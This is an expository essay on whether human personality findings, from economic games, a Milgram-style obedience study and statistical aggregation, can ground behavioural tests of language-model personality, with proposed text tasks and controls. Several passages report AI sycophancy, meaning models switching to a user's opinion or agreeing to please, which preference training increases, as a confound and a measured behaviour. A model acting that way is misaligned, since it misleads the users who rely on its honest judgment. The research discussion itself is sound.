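A language model can't spend its winnings, so it matters whether personality predicts people's choices when the money is imaginary. In *It pays to pay*, Loennqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz (2010; usually cited as 2011, the date of the journal version) had 60 people play a prisoner's dilemma for real money and another 60 play it hypothetically. The paid players were less generous. Low neuroticism and high openness predicted cooperation among them, but no trait predicted behavior in the hypothetical game. The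 researchers concluded that real decisions reveal more about a person's preferences and urged psychologists to pay their participants.

Groups of 60 are too small to show that this is generally true, though if it were, it would be a serious problem for every test in which a model divides imaginary dollars. A study of 60 people has only about a 15 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .12. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other also do not establish that the groups differ. Even if the correlation were .30 among the paid players and exactly zero among the others, the difference would not be significant.

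Thielmann and colleagues tested the same idea on far more data. They had 79 samples with real payments and 23 without for neuroticism, and 108 with and 46 without for openness. The correlations were almost identical with and without payment for 25 of the 28 traits they compared, including all of the Big Five. The exceptions were narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, which were more strongly related to selfish play when the money was imaginary. The meta-analysis is much better evidence, and it supports using hypothetical games to study how traits relate to choices.

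Payment affects how generous people are. In the Verona study, 259 students played a hypothetical prisoner's dilemma in an online survey and, at least a week later, a paid one in the laboratory. The proportion who would defect whatever the other player did rose from 8 percent in the hypothetical game to 19 percent in the paid one. Most students were conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if the other player does. Because this category was so common, about 66 percent of students would have fallen into the same category both times by chance, and 72 percent actually did.

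Fallucchi and colleagues found that none of the Big Five predicted who would be a conditional cooperator for real money, either alone or when analyzed with other measures. The best predictor was the student's own hypothetical choice. This is weak evidence against the traits, because the questionnaire had only two items for each, and even a sample of 259 people has only about a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of .10. But it fits a principle behind the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological account of how intentions lead to actions. The principle is that a question about a particular act predicts that act better than a question about character in general.

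Repeated play might also bring out personality, because players can reward or punish each other. A 2014 experiment by Kagel and McGee, cited in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026), found that agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the meta-analysis, however, Big Five agreeableness was about equally predictive in repeated and single games. Only the HEXACO version of agreeableness, which is mainly about forgiving people and not retaliating, was clearly more predictive in repeated games.

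### When agreeable people do more harm

Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, found that more agreeable people tended to go further in hurting someone when told to, the opposite of what most people would expect. The researchers followed up an experiment that turned Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the 1960s into a fake television game show. Participants were recruited from the general population in and around Paris and believed they were helping to film a pilot. Each put 27 questions to a contestant strapped to a chair out of sight, and had to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, starting at 20 volts and rising in steps of 20 to 460. The contestant was an actor and the shocks were fake. Recorded grunts began at 80 volts, followed by cries of pain and pleas to stop, and after 420 volts there was silence. Whenever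 a participant hesitated, the host urged them on, up to five times.

In the standard version, 81 percent went to the end, compared with 28 percent when the host left the stage early on.

About eight months later, the researchers paid participants to answer what looked like an unrelated opinion poll, which included a short Big Five questionnaire. They left out participants whose host had walked off, and 66 of the other 69 agreed to take part. People who scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness had given stronger shocks.

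Bègue and colleagues had predicted this. Agreeable people dislike upsetting others and tend to do what others expect, and some questionnaires count compliance as part of the trait. Conscientious people take duties and rules seriously. In the studio, the person they would have had to defy was standing next to them, while the person in pain was behind a door. But the same traits could just as plausibly lead someone to side with the victim, and it is hard to know in advance which effect would be stronger.

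The evidence for this result is thin. With 66 participants, a correlation has to reach about .24 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect a typical effect only if chance exaggerated it. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the experiment, and remembering that they had obeyed might have changed how they described themselves. Other studies of obedience found different results. Bègue and colleagues cite one by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, in which people could refuse an unethical request or report it, and no standard personality measure predicted who did. In Jerry Burger's milder repeat of Milgram's experiment, described in Time's *Replicating Milgram*, people with more empathic concern became reluctant earlier but were no more likely to refuse in the end.

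So the obedience result is a poor basis for claiming that agreeable people are generally more dangerous under orders. Zakazov and colleagues still use it as a human standard for models, comparing it with the shocks given by agreeable and disagreeable personas. A model could fail to match this result, which comes from 66 people, and still behave like an agreeable person.

Their human standard for the ultimatum game is a 2007 study by Mehta, in which people high in agreeableness and openness were more likely to accept unfair offers. The meta-analysis also found a positive correlation for agreeableness, but it was only .07, so many agreeable people will still refuse an unfair offer.

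### Risk-taking tasks

Some laboratory tasks involve no other player. In the Columbia Card Task, a person sees 32 cards face down and turns over as many as they like. Most of the cards add points, but a few take away a large number and end the round. In the "hot" version, the player turns the cards one at a time and sees each result. In the "cold" version, the player only states how many cards they would turn, so this version is easy to give to a language model.

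If one of the n remaining cards is a loss card, each safe card adds 10 points and the loss card subtracts 250, turning another card raises the score on average only when 10(n − 1) is greater than 250, or n is greater than 26. A player who wants the highest average score therefore stops after six cards. Turning only two is cautious, while someone who turns 15 is taking risks that lower the average score. The number of loss cards and the sizes of gains and losses change from round to round, so a researcher can also see whether a player takes them into account.

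People may not behave consistently in risk-taking tasks, so bold extraverts may not reliably turn more cards, or careful, conscientious people fewer, though it seems natural to expect this. Thielmann and colleagues accepted some behavioral measures of traits for their meta-analysis but rejected risk-taking tasks such as choices between lotteries, citing research suggesting that these "may capture states rather than a general and stable trait".

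Inconsistent scores on a task limit how well any questionnaire can predict them. The highest correlation one should expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If scores on a risk task correlate only .25 from one month to the next, even a perfect measure of a trait will not correlate more than about .50 with a single session, and a real measure will correlate less. Still, people who say on questionnaires that they take risks cooperate slightly more in social games when cooperating means relying on someone else. The correlation is .11 both for trustors and in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Loennqvist and colleagues also found that attitude to risk accounted for the link between neuroticism and cooperation in their paid game.

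### Where the figures of .20 and .30 come from

Some papers that test language models put the upper limit on correlations between human traits and behavior at .20, and others put it at .30. The two figures have different origins, and neither is really a limit.

The .30 figure goes back to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Mischel reviewed the research and observed that questionnaire scores usually correlated between .20 and .30 with behavior measured in some other way. He suggested the name "personality coefficient" for correlations of this size. He was describing typical results from studies comparing a questionnaire with a particular response, usually in one situation, but later writers treated .30 as a ceiling.

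Thielmann and colleagues, citing reviews from 2003 and 2016, give .20 as a common estimate of the typical effect in social and personality psychology. That figure may also be the bottom of Mischel's range, but it can't be a maximum if it is typical, since many results are higher. In the recordings of daily life, the correlation between neuroticism and blaming others was .31, which is above both supposed limits.

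Mischel's critics also pointed out that situations do not have much larger effects than traits when both are expressed as correlations. Milgram's experiments are the standard example of the power of a situation, and his changes to the setting had effects equivalent to correlations of .30 to .40, according to a reanalysis cited by Bègue and colleagues. A trait that correlates .20 with behavior has a smaller but not negligible effect.

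A realistic correlation between a trait and a single act or game is about .10 to .20, and .30 is a strong result. Traits can predict behavior better than this when the researcher measures more behavior.

### How averaging raises the correlation

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that Mischel's figures were low because most studies measured behavior only once. Epstein collected records of people's feelings and actions over many days. Records from one day predicted those from another poorly, but averages over many days were stable and correlated more strongly with personality questionnaires.

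A formula gives the size of the improvement. Suppose a researcher measures k different acts, each of which has a correlation of r with the trait, and the average correlation between one act and another is ρ. The correlation between the trait and the total of all the acts is

R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the trait and every act are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, each act has a covariance of r with the trait, so the sum of k acts has a covariance of kr with it. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)ρ, where k comes from the variances of the individual acts and the rest from the correlations between pairs of acts. Dividing kr by the square root of that variance gives the formula.

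If 20 acts each correlate only .15 with the trait and .10 with each other, their combined score correlates .39 with the trait. The numerator of the formula is .15 × √20 = .671, the denominator is √(1 + 19 × .10) = 1.703, and .671 / 1.703 = .39.

| Number of acts | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|
| 1 | .15 |
| 5 | .28 |
| 20 | .39 |
| 100 | .45 |
| No limit | .47 |

The first few acts add most to a trait's correlation with total behavior. That correlation can never exceed r/√ρ, where r is the trait's correlation with a single act and ρ is the correlation between acts. The limit is .47 here, and it is lower when the acts are more strongly correlated. Two plays of the dictator game correlate about .75, and agreeableness correlates .16 with one play. Twenty plays would raise this only to .18, because they mostly measure the same habit. Using different games is not much better. With a correlation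 of .12 for each game and .40 between games, six games give .17, and adding more would give at most .19. To predict behavior well from agreeableness, a researcher has to measure more than how people divide money, for instance how they handle criticism or requests for help.

The formula also assumes the researcher has scored every act in the right direction. If agreeable people obey a cruel instruction more often, a researcher who counts obedience as disagreeable will lower the total by including it.

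### What a fair test of a model needs

A developer who wants to show that training has made a model behave more agreeably needs more evidence than one dictator game, or fifty rewordings of it, can provide. The developer should test the model before and after training on perhaps twenty different tasks, including some in which nobody exchanges money. The report should give the total score alongside the individual results so that readers can see whether one task produced the whole effect.

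The developer should take the expected direction for each task from human data, preferably a meta-analysis, and write it down before running the model. A developer who simply assumed that agreeable people are nice would predict the wrong result for the obedience experiment, if that finding is correct. Where human studies disagree, as they do about obedience, the task can be interesting to run, but the result shouldn't count for or against the model.

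The test should include some tasks that the trait doesn't affect in people. For example, conscientiousness has almost no relation to generosity in the dictator game. If a model trained to be conscientious also starts giving away half its money, the training has probably made it more virtuous in general. A test that measured only tidiness and persistence would miss this.

The tasks should also leave the model a real choice. A prisoner's dilemma in which defecting gains almost nothing will make every model look cooperative. A better test varies the temptation to defect, or varies the offer in an ultimatum game from $0 to $5 to find where the model starts to accept. Imaginary money is acceptable, but the description of the other player needs care. Thielmann and colleagues included only studies in which participants believed they were playing with another person, so their correlations are a poor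 guide to how a model should treat a partner it takes to be a computer.

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. People one standard deviation above average in agreeableness differ from those one standard deviation below by only about a third of a standard deviation in how much they give in the dictator game (2 × .16 = .32). A model that keeps everything when told to be disagreeable and gives everything away when told to be agreeable shifts in the same direction as the human difference, but by much more.

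## Which human behaviors can become tasks for a text-only model

A model that only reads and writes text can blame a colleague or divide $100, but it cannot get drunk, yawn or leave clothes on the floor. Many of the behaviors that distinguish people therefore need a text substitute. For each substitute, a researcher has to consider what besides the trait could raise the score, and add a control that separates its effect from the trait's.

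Training rules out some tasks that would otherwise be easy to adapt from human behavior. Swearing less is one of the better-supported signs of conscientiousness and agreeableness in people, and swear words are easy to count in a transcript. But developers train assistants to be polite, so almost all would get a perfect score, and extra training in agreeableness could not raise it. A useful task leaves a model room to score both higher and lower than it does now.

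### Separating tendency from ability

A model that leaves an error in a report may have skipped the check or may be unable to recognize the error. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents a method for measuring what a model tends to do separately from what it can do. The two measurements together predicted performance better than ability alone.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, including all of the Big Five, with 8,376 multiple-choice items. Each item states a goal and offers three actions. One serves the goal, one follows the tendency and undermines the goal, and one is wrong for an unrelated reason. A model that often picks the unrelated wrong answer probably doesn't understand the task, so its other choices are weak evidence of its tendencies.

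The stakes also vary. In one example for cooperativeness, the model can use a shared computing cluster and finish in an hour, or work alone for five hours, miss a deadline and lose $500. In another, refusing to cooperate destroys the power grid it manages. A model that refuses even then is much more averse to cooperation than one that works alone only when little is at stake.

These items treat a trait as a cause of bad decisions, but most expressions of personality in people, such as an untidy room, do little harm. Romero and colleagues also did not score any model with the battery. They checked only which levels of the tendency each item should detect. GPT-4o wrote the items, and GPT-5.1 then judged those levels. Its judgments matched the intended levels exactly for 30.5 percent of items and came within one level for 83.2 percent.

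Ability matters even more when a researcher has altered the model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Your LLM, Your Style* that activation steering at some layers left models unable to give a readable answer. They kept the unreadable answers in the total so that a broken model would not be mistaken for one with a strong trait. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) steered personality features in a small DeepSeek model and then tested its interpersonal abilities. Running such a test before and after any change to a model shows whether its skills have changed along with its choices.

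### Facets rewritten for machines

Researchers have also tried to redefine the traits themselves. In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) wrote a questionnaire that people fill in about a chatbot after talking to it. They replaced items such as "keeps things neat and tidy" with descriptions of what a chatbot can do, such as "The system pursues a task until it is completed". They left out neuroticism and openness, which experts had judged less relevant to chatbots, and added humor, honesty, artificiality and serviceability.

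They then used factor analysis in two experiments, with 172 and 135 participants, to see which items went together.

| Trait | Facets proposed for chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability, assertiveness, positive energy | Not a separate dimension in either experiment; positive energy became part of agreeableness |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, respect, trust, social sensitivity, flexibility | Found in both, always with compassion, respect and trust |
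| Conscientiousness | Responsibility, productiveness, action orientation | Found in the first experiment only |

Dregger and colleagues suggest that extraversion disappeared because chatbots rarely start a conversation and users don't want them to be assertive. A simpler possibility is that the chatbots were all about equally sociable, so ratings of sociability probably varied too little to form a dimension. One experiment varied the chatbot's humor and the other how machine-like it was, but neither deliberately varied extraversion. The second experiment also had only 135 people rating 89 items, a small sample for factor analysis.

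The ratings record users' impressions, so they can't show whether a chatbot acts on a trait. But the explanation about starting conversations is useful for designing tasks, because a model that only answers questions has little opportunity to be outgoing.

### Extraversion: more than long replies

Reply length is a poor test of extraversion, even for people. Extraverts speak more words, but the link almost disappears in writing. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), more extraverted participants wrote slightly longer messages, but the difference could have been chance (p = .085). Extraversion also had no clear effect on how many turns they took or how many questions they asked.

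Training on human preferences is also a strong rival to extraversion as an explanation for a model's long replies. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on people's ratings of chatbot replies, then had 530 people from 52 countries compare it with the original. The fine-tuned versions' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original, even though the training ratings came from conversations in which the chatbots were instructed to stay under 50 words. Nobody had trained the models to be extraverted, but people preferred longer replies. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57.

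A warmer tone is not reliable evidence of extraversion either. Fine-tuning also raised the score for relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) by 0.63 points on a ten-point scale. A developer who adds extraversion training and preference training together could easily mistake the effects of one for the other. To separate them, the developer can compare the model with a control that gets the same preference training but no extraversion examples.

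Length is more useful as a check on other results. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for it, the fine-tuned models' advantage shrank considerably, though the version personalized to each user kept a significant lead. *When Order Matters* (2026) gave models personality prompts before a debate. Prompts about agreeableness changed how much the models influenced each other but did not systematically change the length of their arguments, so length probably doesn't explain the effect.

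Choosing company is closer to what extraverts do. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes open questions such as how the model would spend a free evening and what it would do at a party where it knows few people. A model doesn't have free evenings or go to parties, so its answer is a story about a person or, at best, a statement of what it would do.

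A work task can include a real choice, such as whether to write a short report from notes alone or message a colleague first. Messaging is sensible if the colleague has information that the notes lack, so the informative cases are those in which the notes are complete and the colleague can offer only company. A model that still messages the colleague is more sociable than one that doesn't, provided both write equally good reports from the notes alone.

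Similarly, a researcher can put the model in a group chat where it may stay silent and count how often it starts a new topic. Routine offers of further help shouldn't count, because assistants learn to make them whatever their personality.

### Conscientiousness: more than following instructions

Following rules seems to translate directly into following instructions, but a high score may reflect ordinary training or ability rather than conscientiousness, because every assistant learns to follow instructions and more capable models make fewer mistakes when they do. One conscientiousness item in the artificial personality questionnaire is that the system carries out the user's instructions "in a focused manner", which is close to a definition of a good assistant.

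Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving the model two competent ways to act. They wrote 3,200 scenarios for 20 behavioral patterns, including the BFI-2's three facets of conscientiousness. In one scenario for organization, six bags of groceries sit on the kitchen counter and floor. The model can sort the groceries now or leave them in the bags and look for things when it needs them.

The instructions for writing scenarios also list motives that the options must not express. Productiveness scenarios offer a choice between doing just enough and putting in extra effort, and the low option must not involve dishonesty or anxiety. Responsibility scenarios offer a choice between leaving problems for others to catch and dealing with them in advance, and the low option must not involve laziness or disorganization.

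These exclusions matter because a model can make the same choice for different reasons. When Liu and colleagues steered a Llama model toward disorganization in two ways, it left the groceries in their bags both times. The explanation in one case was that this felt more spontaneous and flexible, and in the other that it was "not really in the mood to unpack everything", which is closer to laziness.

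Each scenario comes in one of four forms: the model says what it would do itself, advises a user on everyday life, recommends how to handle a task, or handles the task. For a given model and pattern, the highest and lowest scores across the four forms differed by an average of 23.4 percentage points, so results from first-person questions can't substitute for results from tasks.

In the scenarios, option A is always the riskier or less controlled choice and option B the safer one. Without steering, seven models chose A only 21.3 percent of the time, and a general habit of answering B could partly explain that. Swapping the options in half the scenarios would fix this. The scoring also uses only the letter the model states, so it doesn't measure whether the model works in the way it chose, even when it goes on to do the task. The options contain phrases such as "I prefer", so picking one is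 still rather like answering a questionnaire.

In *Susceptibility and resilience to cyber threat*, Weems, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) measured how people behaved in a simulated office, a task that would be easy to turn into text. They told 190 adults that the study was about multitasking and arithmetic. The participants solved accounting problems while emails and pop-ups arrived. Some figures were missing, and a coworker offered an improperly obtained password for looking them up. About 36 percent of participants used it. Security updates protected the system but slowed the work down.

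This is a good design because following the rules means giving up an advantage. Yet conscientiousness correlated only with how securely people said they behaved on computers (.16), and not significantly with what they did in the office. A study of this size has about an even chance of detecting a correlation of .15, so a small link may exist. But until someone finds it, a model that refuses the password has not matched any known behavior of conscientious people, and it may refuse just because it had security training.

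Other tasks can use the same principle:

- To test whether a model checks its work, ask it to summarize a table that contains a wrong total, without mentioning errors. In a separate conversation, ask it to find the error. Only models that can find it when asked should count.
- To test persistence, give it 200 dull entries to sort and see whether it finishes. Limits on reply length could also make it stop early, so the control is to give it the same entries in short batches.
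- To test whether it keeps a rule that nobody enforces, tell it at the start to log every change it makes, then never mention the log again. Afterwards, ask it to repeat the rule. If it can't, it may have lost track of the rule.

### Agreeableness: sharing and giving way

Sharing is the easiest behavior to transfer, because economic games need little adapting. The main alternative explanation for a model's sharing is that it has learned to recommend equal splits whatever the situation. Researchers can test whether its choices respond to the circumstances by using the generosity game described earlier, in which giving costs nothing, and games that vary the temptation to be selfish.

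Yielding is harder to turn into a task. Agreeable people tend to avoid conflict, so a task could test whether a model gives way when a user disagrees, but researchers use the same test to measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Preference training encourages sycophancy. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning raised it by half a point on a ten-point scale. One trust item in the artificial personality questionnaire is "The system believes everything the user says", which would be a serious fault in an assistant.

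Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether 13 small models agree with users more when they play more agreeable characters. Each model played 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and replied to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more. The correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at .87.

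The scores without a character complicate what looks like strong evidence for yielding as a test of agreeableness. On a scale from 0 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees), Llama 3.1 8B scored .36 as an ordinary assistant and averaged .05 when playing characters. Nine of the 13 models agreed less on average in character than out of it. An assistant can therefore agree with users more than an agreeable character does, even when no one has assigned it that trait.

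To control for sycophancy, a researcher can change who the model is dealing with. An agreeable person is considerate toward everyone, while a sycophantic model may give way only to the user. The researcher can have the model negotiate with a supplier on the user's behalf, or settle a disagreement between two colleagues, and see whether it still makes concessions. The task should also distinguish disagreements about preferences from disagreements about facts, since letting a colleague choose the restaurant is agreeable but accepting that 7 times 8 is 54 is an error.

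The reason for giving way matters too. Liu and colleagues have separate scenarios for relieving pressure, following guidance and seeking approval, and they distinguish giving way to relieve pressure from being persuaded. A simple check for persuasion is to have the other person repeat the same demand in some trials and offer a new argument in others. Giving way only to new arguments is good reasoning and is weak evidence about agreeableness.

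### Neuroticism: distress in words

A racing heart or a sleepless night has no counterpart in text, and nothing a model writes can establish that it feels worried. Tests of a model's neuroticism therefore have to rely on its language. Language is still informative because neuroticism in people shows up clearly in what they say, especially in blame, complaints and anger.

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer. Another model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, where 10 is an incoherent breakdown. The average score for Google's Gemma 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

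Soligo and colleagues also tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. They gave the base and assistant versions the same partial replies, cut off before any emotion appeared, and scored the continuations. The Gemma assistant expressed high frustration in 6 percent of continuations and its base model in 2 percent, while the Qwen and OLMo assistants never did. The difference between families therefore comes mainly from assistant training, which may have taught Gemma a style of apology and self-criticism for this particular situation rather than a neurotic personality.

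A developer who adds neuroticism to a model should therefore compare it with its earlier version, not with another company's model. Some trials should use solvable puzzles and accept the right answer. Some frustration is reasonable after seven rejections, so a model that expresses despair only then may just be responding to an unusual situation.

Blame is worth testing separately, since it had the strongest link with neuroticism in the recordings of daily life. The model could write an account of a failed project from records that clearly show nobody was at fault. If the records showed that someone was at fault, naming that person would be accurate reporting and not evidence of neuroticism.

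Cautious choices are a weaker test of neuroticism. Neuroticism has almost no relation to behavior in economic games, and people are inconsistent in risk-taking tasks. Neurotic people may not even be more cautious, because someone who is upset may also act rashly. Assistants also learn caution from safety training. Researchers who include such choices should make delay the more dangerous option in some of them, so that a model can't score high by always choosing the cautious-sounding answer.

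### Openness: curiosity without general knowledge

Counting questions is not enough to measure a model's curiosity, because most of the questions that models ask are not curious. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) classified questions as curious if they explored gaps in knowledge, assumptions or alternatives. Across four sets of conversations, only 17 to 28 percent of models' questions met this definition.

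Another problem is that a model's broad knowledge means it can sound interested in any topic. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) addresses this by scoring only requests for information. If a user mentions that Brazilian football matches have unusual social rituals, a model scores for asking which traditions are popular, but not for saying it is intrigued and then describing the chanting and dancing itself.

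A model may also ask questions because it needs the answers to complete the task. Researchers can control for this by supplying everything the task requires, so that any remaining questions are optional. Even then, the test has little support from research on people. Intellectual curiosity is part of the definition of openness, but the best human evidence concerns word choice and reported activities, not how many questions people ask.

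A researcher can test aesthetic interests by letting the model choose what to work on next, such as a poem or a product manual of the same length. The choices should be descriptions of invented works, because real ones would bias the model toward whatever it knows most about. Long words are the strongest sign of openness in human writing but a bad test for a model, because they also reflect vocabulary and a formal style.

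### A conscientiousness task from start to finish

In people, the organization facet of conscientiousness predicts how neatly they keep files. Training a model in conscientiousness should therefore make it file documents properly more often when nobody has asked it to.

In this task, the model looks after the files of a small workplace. It sees six folders and an inbox, then a new document, such as an electrician's invoice, with the instruction "Save this document." It replies with one line naming a location. The inbox is allowed, and a search function finds documents anywhere, so leaving them there is reasonable. Filing the document in a folder and leaving it in the inbox both take one line, so a talkative model has no advantage. The order of the locations changes each time in case the model favors the first or last.

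The task uses 400 documents from 20 workplaces. Half are for other staff, and half are the model's own working notes, which nobody else will open. If a model files the staff's documents but leaves its own notes in the inbox, its filing may only reflect a tendency to please people.

As a control for ability, the model gets the same documents in a separate conversation and is told to put each one where it belongs. As another control, it gets 50 extra documents and is told to leave them in the inbox. If it files those anyway, it has acquired a fixed habit of sorting and is ignoring what the user wants.

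The researcher tests the original model, a version fine-tuned to be conscientious, and a version fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary assistant text. The researcher gives any questionnaire in a separate conversation, as *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) recommends, because answering it first could influence what the model does next.

**The scoring rule.** A document scores 1 if the model puts it in the matching folder without being told to. It scores 0 for the inbox, a wrong folder or an unreadable reply. The organization score is

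O = 100 × F / C,

where C is the number of documents that all three versions file correctly when told to, and F is how many of those the model files correctly without being told.

Suppose all three versions can file 360 of the 400 documents. The original files 180 unasked, the version with ordinary fine-tuning 200, and the conscientious version 270. Their scores are 50, 56 and 75. The conscientious version scores 25 points above the original, but ordinary fine-tuning alone adds about 6, so the training in conscientiousness accounts for about 19. With only 40 documents, a difference of 19 points could easily be due to chance.

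The simulated office shows that a sensible-looking task may not correlate with conscientiousness in people. Before relying on the filing task, the researcher should give a shorter version to people who have also taken the BFI-2. With about 194 participants, the researcher would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20.

### Behaviors, tasks and controls

The table lists the most promising tasks for each trait, along with reply length, which is useful mainly as a check.

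| Trait | Human behavior | Text task | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Talks more | Length of replies | Preference training | Same preference training without the trait |
| Extraversion | Seeks company | Message a colleague or work alone | The colleague has useful information | Make the notes complete |
| Conscientiousness | Keeps files tidy | File documents unasked | Ability | Same documents with an instruction to file them |
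| Conscientiousness | Works until the task is finished | Sort a long, dull list | Limits on reply length | Same entries in short batches |
| Conscientiousness | Keeps rules | Keep a log that nobody checks | The model lost track of the rule | Ask it to repeat the rule afterwards |
| Agreeableness | Shares money | Dictator game | A learned habit of equal splits | Vary the cost of giving |
| Agreeableness | Avoids conflict | Make concessions in a disagreement | Sycophancy, or a good argument | Disagree with someone other than the user; repeat demands without new arguments |
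| Neuroticism | Complains and expresses anger | Reply to repeated rejection | A style learned in assistant training | Compare with the model's earlier version; include solvable puzzles |
| Neuroticism | Blames others | Explain a failed project | Someone really was at fault | Use records that show no one at fault |
| Openness | Is curious about ideas | Ask optional questions | The model needs the answer | Supply everything the task requires |
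| Openness | Chooses books and art | Choose what to work on next | Breadth of knowledge | Use invented works |

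## Do questionnaire scores predict what models do in borrowed psychological tasks?

The first large attempt to validate personality scores for language models relied mostly on other questionnaires. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44 (*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, preprint 2023, journal version 2025). To vary each model's answers, they changed the wording of the instructions and put a short description of a person before each item, such as someone who likes to remodel homes. This produced 1,250 sets of answers per model.

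The researchers then gave the models 11 more scales measuring qualities that correlate with Big Five traits in people, such as aggression (linked to low agreeableness) and creativity (linked to openness). In the larger models with instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, scores on these scales generally correlated with Big Five scores as they do in people. For example, conscientiousness scores in Google's Flan-PaLM 540B correlated .74 with scores on questions about valuing achievement.

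Checking one questionnaire against another is a weak test because their items overlap in meaning. An agreeableness questionnaire may include an item about starting quarrels, and an aggression scale may include one about getting into fights. A model that has learned which phrases go together will answer both consistently, regardless of how it behaves. Serapio-García and colleagues noticed that validity improved along with models' reading comprehension and reasoning, as it would if the scales mainly measured how well a model understands the items.

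The researchers recognized the problem and added a writing task. They told four models to write social media posts as characters with a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high, and used software to estimate personality from the posts. The estimates correlated .67 on average with questionnaire scores, compared with .38 in people.

But the same prompts produced both the posts and the questionnaire answers. A model told to be extremely anxious will choose the anxious answers and write anxious posts, so the correlation is mainly evidence that it followed the prompt both times. Including both extremes also raises the correlation compared with a human sample, where most people are near the middle. Posts are also samples of writing style, which is weaker evidence than a choice.

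### Five measures of behavior

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their behavior in tasks borrowed from psychology laboratories. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to a Llama model with 405 billion, along with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model answered the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals.

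| Measure | What the model does | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Says how many of 32 cards it would turn over in the Columbia Card Task | Turning more cards |
| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Giving one group the pleasant words and the other the unpleasant ones |
| Epistemic honesty | Answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | Being more confident than accurate |
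| Self-reflective honesty | Sees its answer again and gives a second confidence rating | A larger difference between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposite opinion | Switching to the user's answer |

For both honesty measures, a higher score means less honesty. Half of the factual questions involved invented names, so "I don't know" was an appropriate answer.

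Each model did everything 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The system prompt was empty, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions". Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word.

For each model, trait and task, Han and colleagues estimated whether runs with a higher trait score also showed more of the behavior. They then checked whether each result had the sign they expected from research on people. For example, they expected runs with higher conscientiousness scores to turn fewer cards and runs with higher extraversion scores to turn more. Six traits (the Big Five and self-regulation) and five measures make 30 pairs, and they had a clear expectation for 28.

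### Signs no better than a coin toss

Han and colleagues found that about 24 percent of the associations between questionnaire scores and task behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Among all associations, significant or not, the share that matched the human direction ranged from 45 percent for neuroticism to 62 percent for agreeableness.

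The 24 percent figure is well above the 5 percent expected by chance, so some of these links may be real peculiarities of particular models. But each model's 27 observations are repeated runs under three prompts, and treating them as independent produces too many significant results. The direction of a link could also differ between groups of models. Agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the six large models and less in the six small ones. Both results were significant, but they canceled out in the analysis of all 12 models together.

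The weakness of human correlations could explain the poor match. If every trait had a true correlation of .10 with its behavior, in the human direction, chance would still reverse the sign about 31 percent of the time with only 27 runs. Even a perfectly humanlike model would therefore match only about 69 percent of the signs. GPT-4o matched 68 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64 percent, which is less of a failure than a target of 100 percent would suggest.

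Significant results are a stricter test, because chance rarely produces one in the wrong direction. Under the same assumption, about 91 percent of them should have the same sign as in humans. Only 52 percent do, so weak correlations alone can't explain the mismatch.

Qwen3 235B did much better than the other models, matching 23 of 28 signs (82 percent), and was the only one clearly above chance. Someone guessing 28 unrelated signs would do that well about once in 2,000 attempts, but these signs are related. Han and colleagues expected openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and self-regulation to go with less bias, less overconfidence and more consistent confidence ratings. If a model describes itself more favorably in runs where it is also better calibrated, it will match several signs at once. The result is worth repeating with new tasks, but on its own it is weak evidence that larger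 models act on their traits.

### Where the expected signs come from

The comparison also depends on the expected signs of the human correlations being right, and several have weak support. Han and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Nettle and Liddle, *Agreeableness is related to social-cognitive, but not social-perceptual, theory of mind*, for their expectation that agreeableness predicts sycophancy. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Someone can understand another person's opinion without giving in to it, so the paper is not evidence about sycophancy.

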